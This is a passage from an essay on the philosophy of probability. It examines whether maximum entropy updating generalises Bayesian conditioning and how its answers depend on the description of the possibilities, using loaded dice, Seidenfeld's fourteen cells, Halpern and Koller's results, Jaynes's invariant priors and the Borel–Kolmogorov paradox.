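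In the second half of the argument, Yu claims that the prior over the faces, the rule that conditioning is supposed to match, and the prior over the reports one might receive are connected, so that fixing any two restricts the third. Yu shows this with a deliberately arbitrary rule, which divides all the credence between the two whole numbers on either side of the mean. A mean of 4.5, for example, leads to 0.5 on four and 0.5 on five. Matching this rule also restricts the prior over reports. One cannot consider all means between 1 and 6 equally likely, since the credence in a one would then have to be 0.1 and not 1/6. Yu concludes that such restrictions are unavoidable, and that there is little reason to consider MaxEnt's qualitatively worse than others.

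However, the restriction is much more severe for MaxEnt. Someone who follows the arbitrary rule could give each of the means 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/6, which satisfies the law of total probability exactly and allows for evidence that the die is heavily loaded. Someone whose conditioning matches MaxEnt must give probability 1 to the single report that would leave the probabilities for the die unchanged.

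Yu's own alternative space illustrates the same point. Yu includes every possible set of chances for the six faces and treats them all as equally likely, much as Grove and Halpern did for Judy's officer. Each face again starts with a credence of 1/6. The table shows how a person's credences change when they learn that the mean is 5.

| Extended space | Prior probability of a mean below 2.5 or above 4.5 | Credences in 1 to 6 after learning that the mean is 5 |
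|---|---|---|
| Very long sequences of fair rolls, including the roll in question | Nearly 0 | 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255, 0.478 |
| The same sequences, without the roll in question | Nearly 0 | 0.167 for every face |
| All sets of chances equally likely | 0.124 | 0.040, 0.050, 0.067, 0.100, 0.200, 0.543 |

The last person has a distribution over reports, as every Bayesian must, but his is moderate and he can also learn from ordinary rolls, so his space avoids the problem that Friedman and Shimony found. Yu considers a uniform prior over the possible means and objects that one would have to give up the uniform prior over faces, or invent separate formulas for reports about means and reports about variances. The space in the last row requires neither. It makes means near 3.5 more likely than extreme ones, and it handles both kinds of report by ordinary conditioning.

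Yu's complaint that Bayesians have no standard way to extend the space is more convincing. In the three rows, the credence in a six after the same report is 0.478, 0.167 and 0.543. Someone who prefers the last row has to defend "all sets of chances equally likely", which is as open to question as any other uniform prior. This shows that conditioning needs further assumptions when the evidence is a mean, but it doesn't show that conditioning can't handle such evidence.

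### What it means to generalise Bayes

People who call maximum entropy a generalisation of Bayes may mean that one formula covers both conditioning and updating on expected values. The short proof for events establishes this. The user has to drop constraints that an observation has made obsolete, but a careful person can do that.

A stronger reading is that the rule gives the answer a Bayesian would reach by describing the situation more fully and conditioning on the report. Friedman and Shimony's theorem rules this out for anyone who starts with equal credences in the faces and is not already certain what mean will be reported. The sequences in Skyrms's space satisfy the theorem only because they represent a die that the person is already certain is fair. That certainty fits a physicist with many independent particles much better than a person holding an unfamiliar die.

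Caticha can avoid the theorem by denying that the rule has to agree with conditioning in a larger space. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, but it creates a conflict for a person who knows that he is about to accept some mean but not which one. He can work out now that his credence in "three or four" will never rise and will probably fall, yet under the rule he must keep it at 1/3 until he learns the mean. He avoids this conflict only if the constraint came as a complete surprise, so that he had no credences about what he might be told.

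## Dependence on how the possibilities are described

Nearly every calculation so far has started from the same list of possibilities, the six faces of a die, with equal credence in each. Someone who knows nothing about the next roll could instead list two possibilities, "one" and "more than one". The principle of insufficient reason then assigns credence 1/2 to rolling a one, compared with 1/6 under the longer list. MaxEnt has the same problem, because without constraints it returns the uniform distribution over whatever list the user supplies.

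Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, presents the problem as a disagreement between two people. Mr X distinguishes three outcomes, 1, 2 and 3. Mrs Y considers the same domain but can tell only whether the outcome is 1. Using MaxEnt, Mr X assigns outcome 1 a probability of 1/3, while Mrs Y assigns it 1/2. Some people see no problem because the two are in different experimental situations. Grünwald thinks people who give this reply need to explain what makes two situations different.

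### Fourteen cells for six faces

One might hope that evidence would bring such people together. Result 2 in Seidenfeld's 1986 paper is a case where it doesn't.

Someone looking at a die on a table sees the top face and one or two of the sides. The number on top may be greater than, equal to or less than the total on the visible sides. Each possible combination of top number and comparison is a cell. A one on top is always less, so it has one cell. A three on top is greater if the only visible side is the one or the two, equal if both of these are visible, and less otherwise, so it has three cells. The numbers of cells for top faces one to six are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3, or fourteen in all.

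Now suppose one learns that the expected number on top is 55/14, about 3.93. With six equally likely faces, MaxEnt has to tilt the distribution, and each face becomes 1.161 times as probable as the one below it. With fourteen equally likely cells, the mean is already

(1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 2×4 + 3×5 + 3×6)/14 = 55/14,

so the evidence changes nothing. The table adds the answers for the loaded die, whose mean is 4.5.

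| Possibilities | Mean learned | Credences for top faces 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Six faces | 55/14 | 0.111, 0.129, 0.150, 0.174, 0.202, 0.234 |
| Fourteen cells | 55/14 | 0.071, 0.143, 0.214, 0.143, 0.214, 0.214 |
| Six faces | 4.5 | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 |
| Fourteen cells | 4.5 | 0.032, 0.083, 0.159, 0.135, 0.259, 0.331 |

The evidence concerns only the top face and is the same under both descriptions. Yet the person using six faces considers a four more likely than a three, while the person using fourteen cells considers a three more likely. Learning that the mean is 4.5 reduces the difference between their probabilities for a three from 0.064 to 0.045.

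### Carrying the prior over

The standard reply is that the second person changed the prior along with the description. Someone who gives each face probability 1/6 and then decides to distinguish fourteen cells should divide each face's 1/6 among its cells. If a three has three equally likely cells, each starts at 1/18, not 1/14. Minimum relative entropy updating on a mean of 55/14 multiplies all three by the same factor, since they have the same number on top. Their probabilities then add up to 0.150, the same as the six-face answer.

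How a face is subdivided makes no difference, because the update doesn't change the proportions within it, as in Jeffrey conditioning. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, prove that under any constraint, two descriptions that start with matching priors end with matching posteriors, and Seidenfeld concedes the point.

So the updating rule is consistent across descriptions, and the disagreement in the table comes entirely from the starting distributions. Halpern and Koller show that MaxEnt gives the same answers under two descriptions only when their uniform priors match, which happens when the finer description splits every old possibility into the same number of parts. For example, a die can rest in 24 positions, four for each top face, so listing positions instead of faces doesn't change the answers, but listing Seidenfeld's cells does.

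This reply fully answers the objection for anyone who already has a prior, as Hunter supposes. It doesn't help someone who turned to MaxEnt to find out what to believe when ignorant, because that person needs to know which list of possibilities should get equal credences, and entropy can be calculated only once a list has been chosen.

In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris denies that the two lists in Seidenfeld's example express the same knowledge. He argues that the fourteen-cell list omits the symmetry of the cube, which the critic then uses to ridicule the answer. Paris imagines instead a solid with fourteen faces, numbered 1 to 14, about which nothing else is known. Assigning 1/14 to the first face is now common sense, and it would look absurd to sort the faces into six groups of unequal size and give each group 1/6. The formal problems are the same as before, and only the interpretation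 has changed.

He also proposes a way to restore the missing symmetry. If the comparison between top and sides is worth including, so is the same comparison under every possible renumbering of the faces. Including them all treats every face alike, so a one has credence 1/6 again.

This works for the die because everybody knows what a cube is. Paris, whose framework includes no test of relevance, says that a person who thinks the fourteen cells capture everything relevant should accept 1/14 and "not blame Maxent". He defends a restricted version of insufficient reason, which applies when some relabelling of the possibilities leaves all the constraints unchanged. For example, if the only constraint on two propositions is that their conjunction has credence 1/3, the other three combinations of truth values are interchangeable and get 2/9 each. But a relabelling only reorders the items on a list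 that has already been chosen, and the fourteen cells on Seidenfeld's list are interchangeable too.

### Continuous quantities

A continuous quantity has no finite list of possibilities to count, and whether a distribution is uniform depends on the variable used, as it did for the side and area of a square. If x lies between 0 and 1, a uniform distribution over x gives "x is below 1/2" a credence of 1/2, while a uniform distribution over the cube of x gives it 1/8.

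Jaynes met this problem in his 1968 paper by going back to a discrete list and letting it grow. If n possible points crowd together along the line with density m(x), the entropy of a distribution over them approaches log n plus

−∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

Under a change of variable, m changes with p, as the prior does in relative entropy, so the answer stays the same. But with no constraints, the distribution that maximises this quantity is m itself. This makes m the measure of complete ignorance, which, as Hunter noted, maximum entropy does not supply.

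Jaynes's method was to look for symmetries. If two problems are equivalent as far as a person knows, that person should assign the same prior in both. Consider an unknown length. Someone who measures in inches and someone who measures in centimetres are equally ignorant of it, so m should have the same form in both units, and only m(x) proportional to 1/x does. Suppose a label says that the side of a cube is between 3 and 5 cm. A uniform distribution over the side gives credence 0.5 to "under 4 cm", and a uniform distribution over the volume gives 0.378. The 1/x rule gives

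log(4/3)/log(5/3) = 0.563,

and gives the same figure if one applies it to the volume, because taking cubes multiplies both logarithms by three.

In 1973 Jaynes applied a symmetry argument to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are chosen at random on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. Jaynes observed that the problem specifies neither the size nor the position of the circle. He argued that the answer should therefore stay the same under small changes in both, and that only 1/2 does. His solution is still debated.

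Seidenfeld objected that invariant priors can break Bayesian rules. One problem is that some of these priors, such as 1/x between 0 and 1, have infinite total weight and so are not probability distributions. The prior 1/x puts equal weight on the interval from 1/2 to 1, the interval from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on without end. Infinitely many equal credences cannot add up to 1, because their sum is infinite if they are positive and 0 if they are zero.

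The choice of description can also distort learning, as Jaynes's prior for an unknown chance of heads, θ, shows. He argued that a person in total ignorance should treat the logarithm of the odds θ/(1 − θ) as uniform, which makes the prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This prior puts infinite weight near both θ = 0 and θ = 1. Applying Bayes' theorem anyway, after h heads in n tosses, gives a credence of h/n that the next toss will land heads. After a single toss that lands heads, another head is therefore certain. The constraint rule led to the same mistake with a die, where a single six made another six certain.

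It is also unclear which symmetry applies. A machine that cuts cubes to a length and one that pours a measured volume into moulds would suggest different priors for the same label, and not knowing which machine was used gives no reason to prefer either prior.

### The price of independence

Halpern and Koller asked what a rule would have to give up to avoid the problem altogether. They call a rule representation independent if its conclusions never change when someone redescribes the possibilities without adding or losing information. Their examples show how ordinary such changes can be:

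- With the single proposition "it is colourful", MaxEnt gives credence 1/2. If "colourful" means "red, blue or green", and each colour is a separate proposition that may be true or false, seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the credence is 7/8.
- Someone learns that half of all birds fly. With "bird" and "flies" as the basic terms, MaxEnt gives "bird" 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird", there are three possibilities, and "bird" gets 2/3.

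No rule that always assigns a single credence can pass this test. Suppose that, with no evidence, it gives "colourful" some credence α strictly between 0 and 1. It must then give "red", "blue" and "green" credence α too. If the colours exclude each other, "red, blue or green" has credence 3α. But it means the same as "colourful", so it must also have credence α.

Rules that may give a range of probabilities do hardly better. If the evidence only rules some possibilities out, a representation-independent rule can conclude only that the probabilities of the rest lie between 0 and 1. Halpern and Koller also consider a stronger requirement, which they call robustness. Under this requirement, adding a new vocabulary and stating how it relates to the old one should not change conclusions in the old vocabulary, as long as the addition implies nothing new in it. Every robust rule is practically the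 same as deduction, because it concludes that a probability lies in some range only if the evidence already implies this, apart from whether the endpoints are included.

Under Shore and Johnson's third axiom, someone who knows nothing that connects a coin and a train should treat them as independent. The most damaging result for defenders of MaxEnt is Halpern and Koller's proof that no representation-independent rule can do this.

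1. Suppose the credence in heads is 1/3 and there is no evidence about whether the train will be late. The rule makes the two independent. Let b be the credence that the train is late.
2. Redescribe the situation with the coin and the proposition "either the coin lands heads or the train is late, but not both". These two distinguish the same four possibilities, and the evidence is still only that heads has credence 1/3. So the rule must make them independent too.
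3. Given heads, the new proposition is true if the train is on time, which has credence 1 − b. Given tails, it is true if the train is late, which has credence b. Independence requires these to be equal, so b is 1/2.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on trains. It applies equally to "the three-sided die shows a one", to "it shows a two" and to "it shows a three", which would all have credence 1/2 and sum to 1.5.

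A person must therefore choose between presuming independence, as MaxEnt does, and getting answers that do not depend on the description. Someone who instead keeps every distribution with mean 4.5 gives a one the same range of probabilities, from 0 to 0.3, whether the die is described by six faces or fourteen cells, but has no view on whether an unrelated coin is independent of the die.

Halpern and Koller offer a compromise. One decides which redescriptions are reasonable, starts with a set of priors that, as a whole, is unchanged by those redescriptions, and updates every prior in it by minimum relative entropy. The set could, for instance, contain every prior that makes the coin and the train independent. Given credences of 0.6 and 0.7 in heads for two coins, the method yields 0.42 for two heads, as MaxEnt does. With no evidence, it gives no definite credence in heads. Its answers stay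 the same under any redescription of the coin alone or of the train alone, but not under one that mixes them, like the redescription in step 2.

### Whether a language is evidence

Objective Bayesians can accept this dependence and defend it by arguing that a language carries evidence. People keep words that mark useful distinctions, so a vocabulary reflects what its users have learned about the world. Halpern and Koller see some merit in this argument and compare it to machine learning, where no method can generalise from data without some bias. But they also describe two agents who have different sensors, and so different vocabularies, and have not yet observed anything. Both can talk about the distance to a tree. If vocabulary were evidence, the agents should have different opinions about that distance, and should swap opinions if they swapped sensors.

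The defence seems strongest for words with a long history of use, and it is much weaker for a newly invented partition such as Seidenfeld's. Landes and Williamson's norms don't remove the need for the defence, because their scoring of many partitions still starts from a list of basic possibilities.

Causal knowledge can sometimes determine which list of possibilities to use. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, notes that both principles can shift credence between causes because of what their effects might be. In the lamp example from the discussion of Judy Benjamin, treating "off", "on and red" and "on and green" as equally likely makes the switch twice as likely to be on as off, merely because the lamp has two colours. Assigning equal probabilities to the switch's positions first, as before, gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on.

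Grünwald's own answer treats MaxEnt credences as stakes that protect a gambler in the worst case, so the right credences depend on the odds. Mr X faces three tickets that each pay three times the stake, and staking a third of his money on each leaves his wealth unchanged whatever happens. Mrs Y faces two tickets that each pay double, so her safe stakes are half on each. If her tickets paid 3 times the stake on outcome 1 and 1.5 times on the alternative, her safe stakes would be 1/3 and 2/3, in agreement with Mr X. On this reading, the two have solved different problems and do not contradict each other.

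The reading also separates safe uses of a MaxEnt distribution from unsafe ones. Both descriptions of the loaded die give 4.5 as the expected number of spots, so either can be used to price a ticket that pays £1 a spot. They give different probabilities for a three, and neither should be trusted much for pricing a ticket that pays on that outcome. This is sensible advice for a gambler, but a bookmaker's odds are not evidence about the die, so accepting the reading means giving up the claim that people's confidence should match the MaxEnt probabilities.

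### Evidence with probability zero

Agreeing on a prior does not always remove the dependence on description. Conditioning on an event of probability zero, as with Skyrms's infinite sequences of rolls, has no unique answer. The classic example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the Earth's surface, and one then learns exactly which meridian it is on. The probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator depends on how one approximates the meridian. If one uses the strip of points within some small distance of the meridian, the strip has the same width everywhere, so all latitudes are equally likely and the probability is 1/3. If one uses the points whose longitude is within some small angle of the meridian's, the strip narrows towards the poles and the probability is 1/2.

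Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, treat the evidence as the limit of a series of constraints. Minimum relative entropy updating cannot use the exact event, because any distribution confined to the meridian has infinite relative entropy to the prior. So they require only that the expected squared distance from the meridian be at most σ². The solution multiplies the prior at each point by

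exp(−a·d²),

where d is the point's distance from the meridian (capped at some maximum, which doesn't affect the result) and a grows as σ shrinks. Letting σ go to zero gives the posterior. It is unique once one has said how to measure distance, and it agrees with ordinary conditioning when the event has positive probability. Distance along the ground gives 1/3, and distance on a flat map with latitude and longitude as its axes gives 1/2.

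Trésor and Lukashchuk acknowledge that this replaces a choice of coordinates with a choice of distance, which they think should be based on how the measurement works. They tested the idea on simulated objects with unknown orientations. One instrument fixed one of the angles almost exactly, while a noisier sensor measured the whole orientation. In 2,000 trials at each noise level, the analyst whose distance matched the first instrument's produced 90 per cent intervals with the right coverage. The other analyst's intervals had the wrong coverage, and the gap widened as the noise grew.

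When nobody knows the geometry of the measurement, one can use data to choose a distance. Trésor and Lukashchuk compared several distances on the magnetism of ancient rocks, where geologists already disagree about how the measured directions scatter. Distances that accounted for the curvature of the sphere predicted held-out measurements slightly better than the flat distance at seven of eleven sites. A distance fitted to the scatter did clearly better than the ordinary distance on the sphere only at the two sites where the directions were most scattered. At the other nine, these two distances were almost indistinguishable.
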